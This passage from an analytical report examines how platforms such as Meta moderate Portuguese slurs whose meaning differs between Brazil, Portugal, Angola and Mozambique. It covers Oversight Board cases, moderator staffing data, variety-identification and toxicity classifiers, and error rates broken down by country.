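| A Portuguese man in Paris calls someone in Porto a *paneleiro* | stays | hidden in Portugal, visible in France | removed |
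| A Brazilian calls a man who makes pans a *paneleiro* | stays | hidden in Portugal unless a reviewer recognises the other meaning | removed unless a reviewer recognises the other meaning |

A ban based on where people post would not protect a man in Porto from insults posted from Paris. Blocking posts from view in Portugal would protect him and interfere less with Brazilians, but Meta would have to hide posts country by country.

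The Board asked Meta to say publicly which of these rules it follows. Meta replied with the description of queues and the "catch all", and marked the recommendation complete. That description covers who reviews a post, but not where Meta removes the post if the reviewer finds a violation.

Two words on Meta's slur lists suggest that it can't be removing every match everywhere. One is *chamar*, a slur in India for a Dalit community, at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. In Portuguese, *chamar* is the everyday verb "to call", as in *vou chamar um táxi* ("I'll call a taxi"). The other is *tante*, one of the Arabic terms that led Meta to remove the post about *zamel*. *Tante* is also the French and German word for "aunt". A worldwide ban on either spelling would delete so much ordinary conversation that Meta would quickly notice, so its systems must consider the language or the market before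 removing a word. This doesn't show that they can distinguish between countries that share a language, which they would need to do for *paneleiro*, because both of its uses are in Portuguese.

Evidence from Europe suggests that platforms rarely remove a post in some countries but not others. *Trading nuance for scale* analyzed 439 million moderation decisions that eight very large platforms reported under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority uniformly across the EU and the European Economic Area. The figures cover every kind of violation and do not include Brazil or Africa. If Meta treats slurs as platforms treat most other violations, a post it removes because of a word on Portugal's list would also disappear in France.

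### Listed words in friendly posts

The best-documented mistakes with slur lists involve posts by or about the people a word insults. In the *zamel* case, according to the Oversight Board, five moderators reviewed an Instagram post that reclaimed Arabic insults for effeminate men. The first took no action, the second removed it, the third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it after another report, and the fifth upheld the removal.

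All five were fluent in Arabic, so sending the post to people who knew the language didn't prevent the mistake. Meta couldn't explain the mistake because moderators don't record their reasons. The post was restored only because a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that employees are less likely to notice posts that aren't in English or that come from groups with few members at Meta.

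Meta later kept *zamel* on its Maghreb slur list but not on its general Arabic one, a reasonable correction because the word is an insult mainly in one region. The same approach could work for *rapariga* in Brazil if Meta were willing to keep separate lists for regions of one country. But the *zamel* change wouldn't necessarily have kept the original post up, because Meta had routed it to both the Arabic and the Maghreb markets. Only a reviewer who applied the exception for reclaimed slurs could have prevented its removal.

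The Board suspected that the guidance was part of the problem, since Meta gives its reviewers detailed instructions only in English. It recommended translating them into Arabic, but Meta refused, arguing that the instructions change quickly and that translations would lag behind or introduce errors. The public rules exist in 68 translations, so Meta evidently can translate policy, though the internal guidance changes more often. A single English text keeps the written rule consistent, but reviewers in Recife and Lisbon may still interpret "explicitly positive" differently when they read *sapatão*.

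In September 2025 a Brazilian woman posted a series of nine images on Instagram about lesbian "grandmothers", women of an older generation whose relationships people usually describe as very close friendships. Two of the images contained the word *sapatão*. Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur, and restored it only after the Oversight Board brought the appeal to its attention. In *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, published in April 2026, the Board quotes her explanation that lesbians like her use *sapatão* "to reclaim it, stripping away its negative connotation". Meta's list was correct here, since *sapatão* is a slur in Brazil, and Meta accepted that she had used it in an explicitly positive way.

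Reviewers in an Argentine case saw too little of the post. In January 2025 a user published a poem across eight images, criticising Javier Milei's government and people who stayed home while others protested. In the second image, the user suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't a *puto*, a *trava* (a slur for trans women), a woman, a pensioner or a student. According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta's software flagged that image and sent it to a moderator, who couldn't see the other seven. The moderator removed it, Meta added a strike to the account, and a second reviewer upheld the decision.

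The fourth image also contained *puto*, but the software didn't flag it, so the word stayed up in one part of the poem but was removed from another. The Board considered it virtually impossible to understand the second image without the rest. Someone from Buenos Aires who saw only that image would have had the same trouble as someone from Madrid.

Meta also discourages these reviewers from guessing at a writer's intent, because guesses could be biased. They may consider intent only when it is clear from the content itself. This protects users from reviewers who imagine hidden hostility, but it disadvantages people who use irony, poetry or in-jokes. The rule is especially awkward in a language with several national varieties, since intent that is obvious to readers in Luanda may not be to a reviewer in Lisbon.

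The same kind of mistake happened in several languages at once in Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), which deals with five posts that the company removed and later restored:

- In Greece, a drag queen used *poústis*, a slur for gay men, to describe herself on a podcast.
- A Turkish-speaking gay man in Berlin called himself *ibne*, a Turkish slur with a similar meaning.
- A commenter addressed another user as *cholo* under a photo of an Ecuadorian singer's band. The word is a slur for Indigenous and mixed-race people that some now use with pride.
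- In a rap battle in the United States, a Black rapper used the best-known English slur for Black people of himself, and his white opponent answered with *cracker*.
- An Indian video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name contains the slur.

The Berlin case is the most relevant to Portuguese speakers abroad. Meta enforced its ban on a Turkish word in Germany, which is consistent with a system that applies slur lists by language as well as by country. Under such a system, a Brazilian lesbian in Lisbon who calls herself *sapatão* could have her post removed even if the word isn't on a list for Portugal.

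These eight posts show that improving the lists isn't enough. Meta eventually accepted that seven of them used slurs in a permitted way, and the eighth image contained no slur. The posts don't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board chose cases in which something had gone wrong, and nobody outside Meta knows how many reclaimed slurs its reviewers correctly leave alone.

### A racist video without a slur

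Slur lists miss attacks that contain no listed word. In May 2025 a Brazilian Facebook user posted a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Captions labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid". Other text mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the post included a monkey emoji. The video compared Black Brazilian players to monkeys. The post had more than 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

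The Oversight Board's February 2026 decision *Emojis Targeting Black People* describes how Meta repeatedly failed to remove a video. A classifier rated the video harmless, and users' reports weren't prioritized for human review. A software fault then prevented proper translation and sent the video for its first assessment to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. When users appealed, reviewers again left it up. Meta removed it in July, after the Board had selected the case, and said it had fixed the fault.

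A reviewer who couldn't read Portuguese could have seen the film clip and the clubs' names but missed the text about Brazilian boys. Translation might have helped, but it doesn't fully replace a native reader. In a survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read Mandarin posts in translation judged their harmfulness differently from people who read the originals.

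Adding the monkey emoji to a slur list would have been a bad fix. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on Facebook and the 150 most popular on Instagram, and found that it mostly accompanied monkey videos, memes and pranks. Meta instead gives reviewers a list of emojis that can be racist and tells them to consider the whole post. That is the right approach for *preto* too, but it requires enough reviewers who can understand the whole post.

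### How many people read the Portuguese posts

Since 2023 the Digital Services Act has required large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Portuguese is one of these languages because of Portugal, so the reports also give some idea of how platforms staff moderation in the language spoken in Brazil.

In November 2023 X reported 41 Portuguese speakers among its 2,294 moderators worldwide, according to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). It had 81 German speakers and 52 French speakers, and every moderator knew English. If the 41 each worked 40 hours a week in shifts around the clock, about ten would be on duty at a time.

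Whether 41 is few depends on how much people write in Portuguese. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) compares the number of moderators for each language with the amount of content in it. The researchers averaged the moderator numbers that six platforms reported between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, counting zero for any EU language a platform didn't mention. They estimated the amount of content in each language from 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its estimates using native speakers' judgments.

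The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Portuguese got 9% of that allocation, or about 2.4 moderators per million posts, and Arabic and Spanish got 7% each. The gap was smaller on YouTube, where these three languages got 55% of the English allocation on average.

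The English figure may be slightly too high. If the researchers counted all of X's moderators as English-speaking, they included people who work on German or Portuguese posts. But only a small share of the 2,294 spoke these languages, so correcting for this would leave most of the gap. The ratio also doesn't measure how many moderators a language needs, because abuse may be more common or harder to recognise in one language than in another.

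In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues estimated what staffing on this scale could achieve. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. The team then simulated a system in which software ranks new tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and moderators review the highest-ranked tweets first. With the moderator numbers X had reported, the simulated system substantially reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "remained effectively unmoderated".

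This is a simulation, and Tonneau and colleagues deliberately assumed that reviewers work more slowly than they probably do on real platforms, so X's moderators may have achieved more. But five months after that day, 80% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages were still online.

None of these figures separates Brazilian from European Portuguese. X reported one number for the language, the researchers estimated one volume of Portuguese posts, and Tonneau and colleagues sampled Portuguese tweets without separating them by country. Meta's and TikTok's numbers are even harder to interpret. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) points out that both companies noted that moderators outside the EU also work in Portuguese, so a count of staff inside the EU misses some of the people who review Portuguese posts. INACH, a network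 of organisations that monitor online hate, found that none of the platforms' reports it reviewed broke down hate speech enforcement by country.

X's 41 moderators could all be Brazilian, or all Portuguese. If X had hired them in proportion to native speakers, about 36 would be Brazilian, leaving five for Portugal, Angola and Mozambique together. Keeping one moderator from a country on duty at all times takes at least five people, before holidays and illness, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time moderator works about 40. Hiring five from each of the three smaller countries would have left only 26 for Brazil, where most of the posts presumably come from.

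Rare words may not need round-the-clock cover. Moderators from any country could handle ordinary posts and pass those containing words like *cabra* or *preto* to a colleague from the right country, who might answer the next morning. Until then, the post would stay up or hidden, depending on how dangerous it looked.

### Other ways to divide the work

In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared how platforms handle Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, each of which is used in more than one country. Over 18 months at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, they interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

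They describe Meta, X and YouTube as taking a global approach, generally applying the same rules to everyone. Company staff said this was easier to apply to billions of posts and harder for governments to manipulate. Moderators liked having only one set of rules to learn. The "global" label doesn't fully fit Meta, because it uses local lists of slurs to apply its global rule.

TikTok varies some of its rules by country. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that the company had divided the Middle East and North Africa into three groups of countries. The moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it if it came from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians couldn't.

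This approach takes local differences seriously, but it has two drawbacks. Moderators often forgot which interpretation applied where, and several couldn't remember the details during their interviews. Software could fix much of that by showing the relevant country's rule next to each post. A harder problem is that a platform that adopts a country's norms can silence the people who want to change them, such as women's rights activists or gay people in a conservative country. For Portuguese, a company can avoid this by adapting its word lists to each country while keeping the same rules against attacking people. Portugal's list would then affect how a reviewer reads *cabra*, but the rules protecting women from abuse would be the same there as in other Portuguese-speaking countries.

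JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site with three million users, has moderators from each Swahili-speaking country review posts from their own country, according to that country's norms and laws. It relies mainly on people instead of software. Elswah and colleagues found this the most promising approach and report that users were satisfied, but they question whether it could work for a much larger platform. Following national law also carries some of the same risk as TikTok's method, particularly where the law restricts criticism of the government.

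The survey can't show whether JamiiForums makes fewer mistakes. Only 22% of the Swahili-speaking respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 41% of Maghrebi Arabic speakers, 42% of Quechua speakers and 58% of Tamil speakers. But the platforms people used most were Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, so the low figure mostly reflects moderation on those platforms. Fewer removals could also mean that these platforms moderated Swahili less closely. Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody moderated it.

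Whichever rules a platform adopted, it often gave moderators posts from countries they didn't know well. Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf. Most Swahili moderators were Kenyan, because outsourcing companies in Kenya hired locally to avoid visas. A company that moderated Portuguese from a single office in Lisbon or São Paulo would have the same incentive to hire locally, and might have no Angolans reviewing posts from Angola. Hiring Angolans who already live in Lisbon would help, though some may have grown used to how people speak in Portugal.

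Hiring procedures narrow the range of reviewers further. Applicants for jobs reviewing Swahili posts had to pass an English test, and recruiters asked them few questions about their knowledge of the region. Training usually lasted two weeks and relied mainly on Western examples, such as posts by American celebrities. A similar English test in Maputo would exclude many people who know local insults well but never learned English.

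The pace of the work makes these problems worse. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which over eight hours without a break is 29 to 41 seconds each. In that time, a Brazilian reviewer who doesn't recognise a Mozambican word can hardly look it up, and asking a colleague would take as long as several other decisions. A rule that reviewers should forward posts with unfamiliar words will work only if the company doesn't count the time against them.

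### What changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would treat most hate speech as a less severe violation and rely less on software to find it. Previously, its systems had found and removed violations automatically. They can still detect possible hate speech, but Meta told the Oversight Board that it now bases removals on reports from users and from organisations it calls Trusted Partners. It makes exceptions for countries in crisis and for particular risks. The Oversight Board reports that in Kenya, for instance, Meta is continuing automatic detection and removal until after the 2027 elections.

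For Portuguese, the change should make software less likely to take down a harmless post because a word is on the wrong country's list. If nobody in Porto objects to *paneleiro* in a post about pans, nobody will report it. But the Argentine user posted the poem after the announcement, and Meta's software flagged it for review although no user had reported it. Either the change didn't take effect everywhere at once, or it left more room for automation than the announcement suggested.

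Relying on reports also favours groups with many members online. The Brazilian monkey video got 12 reports from about 22,000 views, or about one for every 1,800. At that rate, a racist post that 1,000 Mozambicans saw would more likely than not get no reports. The rate would be even lower in a group whose members agree with the post. People can also report in bad faith, as the homophobic trolls did with the Arabic account, and a system that acts on reports gives them more influence.

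According to the Oversight Board, Meta has also begun to use large language models to double-check enforcement decisions, mainly for content that another part of the system has already flagged for removal. This check could have stopped Meta from deleting part of the tribute to lesbian grandmothers, if the model had recognised it as a tribute. It would not have helped with the monkey video, because the classifier had rated the video harmless and no second check would have followed.

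The second opinion could therefore reduce wrongful removals without reducing missed abuse, and could increase missed abuse if the model recognizes only one country's usage. If a woman in Lisbon reports *lá vem a cabra outra vez* and a Portuguese reviewer decides to remove it, a model trained mostly on Brazilian text might classify the comment as harmless because it reads *cabra* literally, as "goat". Meta hasn't said whether it tells the model which market a post comes from.

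## Classifying a post when its country is uncertain

A model can classify *cabra* as an insult if the comment is labelled as coming from Portugal, but a post's origin is often unclear. A platform has to guess it from the text, the account and the people who see the post. Part of this task is what computational linguists call variety identification, guessing automatically which national variety a writer has used. The guess may be wrong, so the platform needs a way to act on it without treating it as a fact.

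### Clues to a writer's country

| Clue | Examples | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | *António* and *facto* ("fact") in Portugal, *Antônio* and *fato* in Brazil | Angolans and Mozambicans use the Portuguese spellings, and many people leave out accents online |
| Grammar | *estou a ler* ("I'm reading") in Portugal, *estou lendo* in Brazil | people in parts of southern Portugal also use the second form |
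| Vocabulary | "bus" is *autocarro* in Portugal, *ônibus* in Brazil and *machimbombo* in Mozambique | the writer may be quoting or imitating someone |
| Names and topics | football clubs, cities, politicians | people write about other countries |
| Account location | profile, phone settings, network address | emigrants, tourists, joke locations |
| Audience | where followers and commenters live | a post can spread abroad later |

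The Brazilian student in Lisbon writes *aquele preto é o melhor professor da faculdade*, but a Portuguese student could have written the same words, so the text doesn't identify her as Brazilian. Her account location correctly points to Portugal, but it doesn't show that she learned the word *preto* in Brazil. Her older posts might, if they contain *ônibus* and *estou lendo*. A platform should therefore make separate guesses about the writer's variety of Portuguese, which helps explain what she meant, and her readers' location, which helps predict how they will take it.

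Names can mislead people as well as software. *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016) describes a sentence from Portugal about three Brazilian football clubs, Grêmio, Fluminense and Cruzeiro, which annotators misclassified as Brazilian. They did so even though it used *médio* for a midfielder and *época* for a season, where Brazilians would write *meia* and *temporada*. In general, people were better at noticing that a text was not in their own variety than at recognising one that was. So a moderator in Lisbon is more reliable when she rules out Portugal as a post's origin than when she identifies a post as Portuguese.

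A post that quotes someone else can contain conflicting clues about its country. Suppose a woman in Porto posts an abusive message that a Brazilian ex-boyfriend sent her. The grammar is Brazilian, but the account is Portuguese and the insult isn't hers. Classifiers often treat quoted insults as the poster's own. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at harmless tweets that hate speech classifiers had scored as very hateful, and found that many mentioned somebody else's hate speech. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

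### An identifier with two answers

Sousa, Almeida and colleagues (2025) present the best-documented recent tool in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches*. They gathered 7.3 million texts from news, literature, law, politics, the web and social media, and trained a model to classify them as European or Brazilian Portuguese.

There were too many texts to label by hand, so the team inferred each text's variety from its source. Articles from the newspaper *Público* and speeches in the European Parliament counted as European Portuguese, while articles from *Folha de São Paulo* and speeches in Brazil's Senate counted as Brazilian. For tweets, the team used location and kept those from Portuguese towns and cities. A tweet by a Brazilian in Lisbon could therefore have entered the training data as European Portuguese.

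There are only about 5,500 Brazilian social media texts, and they come from false news stories on WhatsApp and from HateBR, the dataset of Instagram comments about politicians, half of which are offensive. The model could have learned to treat political abuse as a sign of Brazilian Portuguese. If so, it would tend to label angry Portuguese posts as Brazilian, and they would be judged by Brazilian norms. Sousa and colleagues didn't test for this.

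They started from BERTimbau, a language model that other researchers had trained on Brazilian text, and acknowledge that this may bias the result. For the final round of training, they took equal numbers of texts for each variety and each type of source. The smallest group had about 3,700 texts, so the model was probably trained on around 44,000 rather than the full 7.3 million. They also replaced some words in the training texts with general labels such as NOUN so that the model would rely less on topics and names.

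The model had an F1 score of 85.0% on 857 texts that people had labeled as European or Brazilian Portuguese, and 77.3% on 5,226 translations with the same content in both varieties. The F1 score combines how often the model was right when it named a variety with how many texts in that variety it found. The translations are harder to classify because names don't help. A model that relies on names gives both versions the same answer and gets one wrong. Hiding words during training improved the score on the translations by about ten points.

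Neither test consisted of social media posts, which are usually much shorter. Sousa and colleagues asked three linguists to label 50 texts of each type and allowed them to answer "undetermined".

| Type of text | Texts that at least one linguist called undetermined | Agreement on the others (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News | 4% | 0.90 |
| Politics | 10% | 0.87 |
| Web | 20% | 0.84 |
| Law | 34% | 0.73 |
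| Literature | 36% | 0.51 |
| Social media | 42% | 0.94 |

The linguists agreed almost perfectly about social media posts that contained a clue to their country. But many posts had none, and a better model wouldn't help with those. The identifier has no "undetermined" answer, and its creators left texts labeled "Both" out of the first test. The 85% accuracy therefore applies to texts that people could place, and a platform can't assume the same accuracy for a post like *olha aquela rapariga* ("look at that girl").

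The identifier has no label for Angola either. If a post from Luanda begins *O director da escola* ("the school's headmaster"), the model would probably label it European, because the old spelling with a *c* matches the *Público* articles in the training data, which predate Portugal's spelling reform. If the post instead begins with *me liga* ("call me"), which puts the pronoun first as Brazilians do, the model might label it Brazilian. A score of 0.9 in either case would mean only that the post looks much more like one variety than the other, not that there is a 90% chance the writer is from that country. A system that treated the score as that probability would apply Portuguese or Brazilian norms to an Angolan and record high confidence.

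Sousa and colleagues name African Portuguese as a priority for future work. *UBC-DLNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) uses a collection called AfriSenti that lists Mozambican Portuguese as a separate variety. The collection's labels record whether a text is positive or negative, so they could help a model recognise Mozambican writing but not what offends Mozambicans. Newer tests mostly cover only Portugal and Brazil. *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, tests whether language models can tell it from Brazilian Portuguese and includes regional expressions from places such as the Azores and Trás-os-Montes, but it has no category for Angola.

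Until a better identifier exists, a platform can add its own "unknown" answer and let strong evidence from the account override the text. For example, if a user has posted from Luanda for years, the platform can infer without a language model that the user may be Angolan.

### From a guess to a decision

A platform doesn't have to settle on one country before it judges a post. It can estimate how likely the post is to be offensive in each country, and weight each estimate by the chance that the post comes from there:

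P(offensive | post) = sum over countries of P(country | post) × P(offensive | post, country)

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, someone posts *olha aquela rapariga* under a photo of a woman. The chance that the post is offensive is 0.70 if it is Brazilian and 0.05 if it is Portuguese.

| Chance that the post is Brazilian | Calculation | Chance that it is offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
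| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.635 |

Whether to remove the post depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let R be the harm from a wrongful removal, M the harm from missed abuse, and p the chance that the post is offensive. The expected harm is (1 − p) × R from removing the post and p × M from leaving it up. Removal is better when p is greater than R / (R + M).

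If missed abuse and wrongful removal are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The post then stays up in the first row and comes down in the second. The decision changes when the chance that the post is Brazilian passes 0.69. If missed abuse is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the post comes down in both rows. If wrongful removal is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the post stays up in both.

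The rule gives bad results if the country probabilities are bad. Brazil has about 20 times as many native speakers as Portugal, so a company that based them on population alone would give Brazil a probability of 0.95. The chance of offence would then be 0.67. If the company considered both kinds of error equally bad, it would remove the phrase whenever it had no other clue to the country, including in posts from Porto. Brazil's norms would again apply to everyone, even though nobody had chosen that policy.

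Population alone is a poor basis for estimating a post's country, because the word is also evidence. People in Portugal often say *rapariga*, while most Brazilians seldom do. If the Portuguese use it 20 times as often per person, this offsets Brazil's larger population, and the post is equally likely to come from either country. The chance of offence is then 0.375, and the post stays up. This reasoning disadvantages women in Recife, because the harmless Portuguese uses make the Brazilian insult look more innocent than it is. The only real remedy is better evidence about the account. A post from an account in Recife should get a high probability for Brazil whatever the word suggests.

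Suppose the post could also come from Angola, with probabilities of 0.6 for Brazil, 0.2 for Portugal and 0.2 for Angola, and nobody has asked Angolans about the word. The total is between 0.43, if no Angolan would mind it, and 0.63, if every Angolan would. With a threshold of 0.5, the missing judgment could change the decision, so the post should go to a person who knows Angolan usage. With an identifier that can answer only Brazil or Portugal, this gap would go unnoticed, because Angola gets a probability of zero.

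The formula handles uncertainty about a post's country and shouldn't be used to compromise between countries' norms. If a company knows that half of a post's readers are in Recife and half are in Porto, it has no such uncertainty, and averaging their norms would serve neither group.

### Classifiers away from home

The formula also needs a reliable estimate of offensiveness for each country, and most available Portuguese training data is Brazilian. Classifiers have trouble even when they are trained and tested on Brazilian data. Moreira, Gibrim and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Data Repositories for the Analysis and Detection of Toxicity*, trained the same kind of classifier on each of six datasets and tested each one on all six. They used macro-F1, which averages the scores for toxic and non-toxic texts so that a classifier can't do well by ignoring the rarer kind. A perfect score is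 1.

| Training data | Score on the same dataset | Best score on another | Worst score on another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateBRXplain (Instagram) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| OffComBR (news comments) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| ToLD-BR (Twitter) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Fortuna and colleagues (Twitter) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| TuPy (Twitter) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| OLID-BR (mostly YouTube) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

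Moreira and colleagues mainly blame the inconsistent labeling of swear words. In OLID-BR, nearly every comment containing *puta* is labeled toxic. In ToLD-BR and TuPy, many aren't, because the writers use the word only for emphasis. A classifier trained on OLID-BR would therefore flag a lot of ordinary slang elsewhere.

That explanation is plausible, but the datasets also contain very different amounts of abuse. About 85% of the OLID-BR comments are toxic, compared with 20% in OffComBR and 10% in TuPy. A classifier trained on OLID-BR therefore learns to rate almost any comment as likely abuse. On OffComBR it scored 0.24, not far above the 0.16 it would get by calling every comment toxic. Some of the drop might disappear if the researchers adjusted the threshold for calling a comment toxic to suit each dataset.

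Although Moreira and colleagues treat all six datasets as Brazilian, Fortuna and colleagues' dataset mixes both varieties, and its annotators were probably Portuguese. The classifier trained on ToLD-BR scored 0.64 on it, close to the 0.67 of the classifier trained on the dataset itself. Most abusive tweets contain insults that both countries recognise, so a classifier could misjudge every *cabra* and *rapariga* without losing much of its average score. The close scores therefore don't show that the border hardly matters. The comparison does show that a low score in Portugal wouldn't be enough to prove a difference in norms, because Brazilian classifiers also get low scores on Brazilian data.

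In a study from Portugal, *Leveraging Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Portuguese Social Media Posts*, Ramos, Batista and colleagues (2024) used about 24,000 YouTube comments and 21,500 tweets about Black people, Roma, migrants and LGBT people. Their first keyword search returned mostly Brazilian tweets, so they kept only tweets posted in Portugal.

Ramos and colleagues' best model for YouTube was a version of BERTimbau further trained on 229,103 tweets in European Portuguese. It reached an F1 score of 87.1% for hate speech, 1.8 points above the ordinary BERTimbau. Two models previously trained on the Brazilian comments in HateBR did about as well as the ordinary version. Ramos and colleagues take the result as confirmation that Portugal needs its own resources, but the gain is small. They also trained all these models on their Portuguese data before testing them. The study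 therefore shows that a Brazilian model can adapt well when trained on thousands of local examples, but not how many mistakes it would make if a company used it in Portugal unchanged.

The results for tweets were much worse. The best of these models scored 47.3%, and GPT-3.5, which had no special training for the task, scored 50.2%. Part of the gap comes from the data, because hate speech made up 65% of the YouTube comments but only 11% of the tweets. If the test sets had the same proportions, a program that labeled everything hateful would score about 79% on YouTube and 21% on Twitter.

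The strongest evidence that classifiers perform differently in countries that share a language comes from English. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label 20,000 random tweets from a single day for each of four countries. They scored classifiers by average precision, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every hateful tweet above all the others.

| Country | Perspective (Google's tool) | Best open-source classifier |
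| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| United States | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Kenya | 9.1% | none found |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |

A company that tested Perspective only in India would badly overestimate how well it works in Nigeria. Comparisons between rows need some care, since average precision tends to fall when hate is rarer, and the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. Comparisons within a row don't have this problem. In Nigeria, a classifier built for the country scored more than three times as high as Perspective, though it had an advantage because its creators and the HateDay annotators used partly the same definition of hate speech. In India, the local classifier did much worse. Building a classifier for one country can help a lot, but it doesn't always produce a good one.

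HateDay didn't divide Portuguese by country. For the language as a whole, Perspective scored 94.6% on short test sentences written by researchers, 30.9% on existing datasets and 14.5% on random tweets. One reason for the low score on tweets is that offensive but not hateful tweets were 19 times as common as hateful ones in Portuguese, the highest ratio in the study, and outnumbered them even among the tweets the classifier rated most hateful. A system that can't separate swearing from hatred will make more mistakes where people swear more freely.

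Direct tests between Spanish varieties are scarce. HaSCoSVa, a 2023 dataset, contains 4,000 tweets about immigrants, 2,500 from Spain and the rest from Latin America. *Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection* (Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar, 2025) reports that HaSCoSVa's creators found that models detect hate differently in the two varieties. Portuguese lacks a dataset like this, with one set of instructions and a label for the variety of every post. With one, a team could train a model on Brazilian posts, test it on posts from Portugal without adjustment, and then do the reverse.

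Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. The best models of 2026 are probably more accurate about how people speak in Portugal, but they may still favour Brazilian usage. *ALBA* notes that it is hard to get a language model to write without Brazilian influence, even when the prompt is in European Portuguese.

### Does translation bring the source country's norms with it?

Piot and colleagues found three suitable hate speech datasets from Portugal but couldn't obtain any of them. Instead, they combined ten datasets from Spain into a collection of 82,233 posts, about a quarter of them hateful, and had a language model translate each post into European Portuguese. They chose a model that supports the European variety because most commercial tools default to Brazilian Portuguese. Each translation kept the label of the Spanish original.

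This design therefore carried Spanish norms into the Portuguese data, because nobody in Portugal judged the posts. If Spanish annotators accepted a remark containing *negro*, the translator had to choose between *negro* and *preto*, and the classifier would learn that the chosen word was harmless in Portugal. The translated posts also kept the targets of the Spanish originals. *Sudaca* is a slur in Spain for people from South America, and it has no exact Portuguese equivalent. Hostility towards Brazilians in Lisbon has its own vocabulary, which no translation from Spanish would produce.

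Piot and colleagues consider the translated data a practical solution, partly because the main themes and emotions of the Spanish posts survived. This shows the translation was reasonably faithful, but the translated posts may still be a poor sample of Portuguese hate speech.

Their tests can't show whether the labels hold in Portugal, because the test posts were translations as well. Nemo, one of the three models they trained, had a macro-F1 of 0.75 when trained on the Portuguese translations and tested on others. When trained on the Spanish originals, it scored 0.80 in Spanish and 0.72 in Portuguese. The Portuguese scores measure how well the model can predict a Spanish annotator's opinion from a Portuguese sentence. Someone could check whether Portuguese annotators agree by giving them a thousand of the translated posts and counting how many labels they would change.

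Imported norms can look strange, as they do in HurtLex, the word list that Moreira and colleagues used to analyse their datasets. HurtLex began as an Italian list of hurtful words and now exists in more than 50 languages. The Portuguese version files *viado*, the Brazilian slur for gay men, under plants, probably because Italians use *finocchio*, "fennel", as a slur for gay men. It also lists *mulher*, the ordinary word for "woman", under female genitalia. A researcher can work around such entries, but a filter that blocked every word on the list would delete any post containing *mulher*.

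A dataset can import one country's norms without any translation. Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to generate most of the 53,274 sentences in *ToxSyn-PT*. They call the language Portuguese in the title and abstract, and mention Brazilian Portuguese only later. They chose the targeted groups partly because Brazilian law protects them, and included Indigenous Brazilians but not Roma, one of the main targets in datasets from Portugal. This choice is reasonable for Brazil, but a developer in Lisbon who saw only the dataset's name could miss the omission of Roma.

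Translated or generated posts can still be useful for a first round of training, before a model is trained on local examples. They shouldn't be used to test the model, because a classifier that has learned Spain's norms will score very well on a test that contains the same norms.

### Error rates by country

A good average can hide a classifier that fails in one country. Imagine a test of 1,000 posts, again with invented numbers.

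| Country | Posts | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Portugal | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

The classifier gets almost one in three posts from Portugal wrong, although its average error rate is only 7.5%. That average can improve while the rate for Portugal gets worse. If the next version lowers the Brazilian rate to 4% and raises the Portuguese one to 38%, the average falls to 7.4%, and a team that watched only the average would release the new version.

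An auditor should also count harmless posts removed separately from offensive posts left up, because the same 30% error rate can require opposite fixes. If all 30 Portuguese errors are harmless uses of *rapariga* that were removed, the company needs to make the classifier more lenient with that word. If they are insults with *cabra* that were left up, the company needs to make it stricter.

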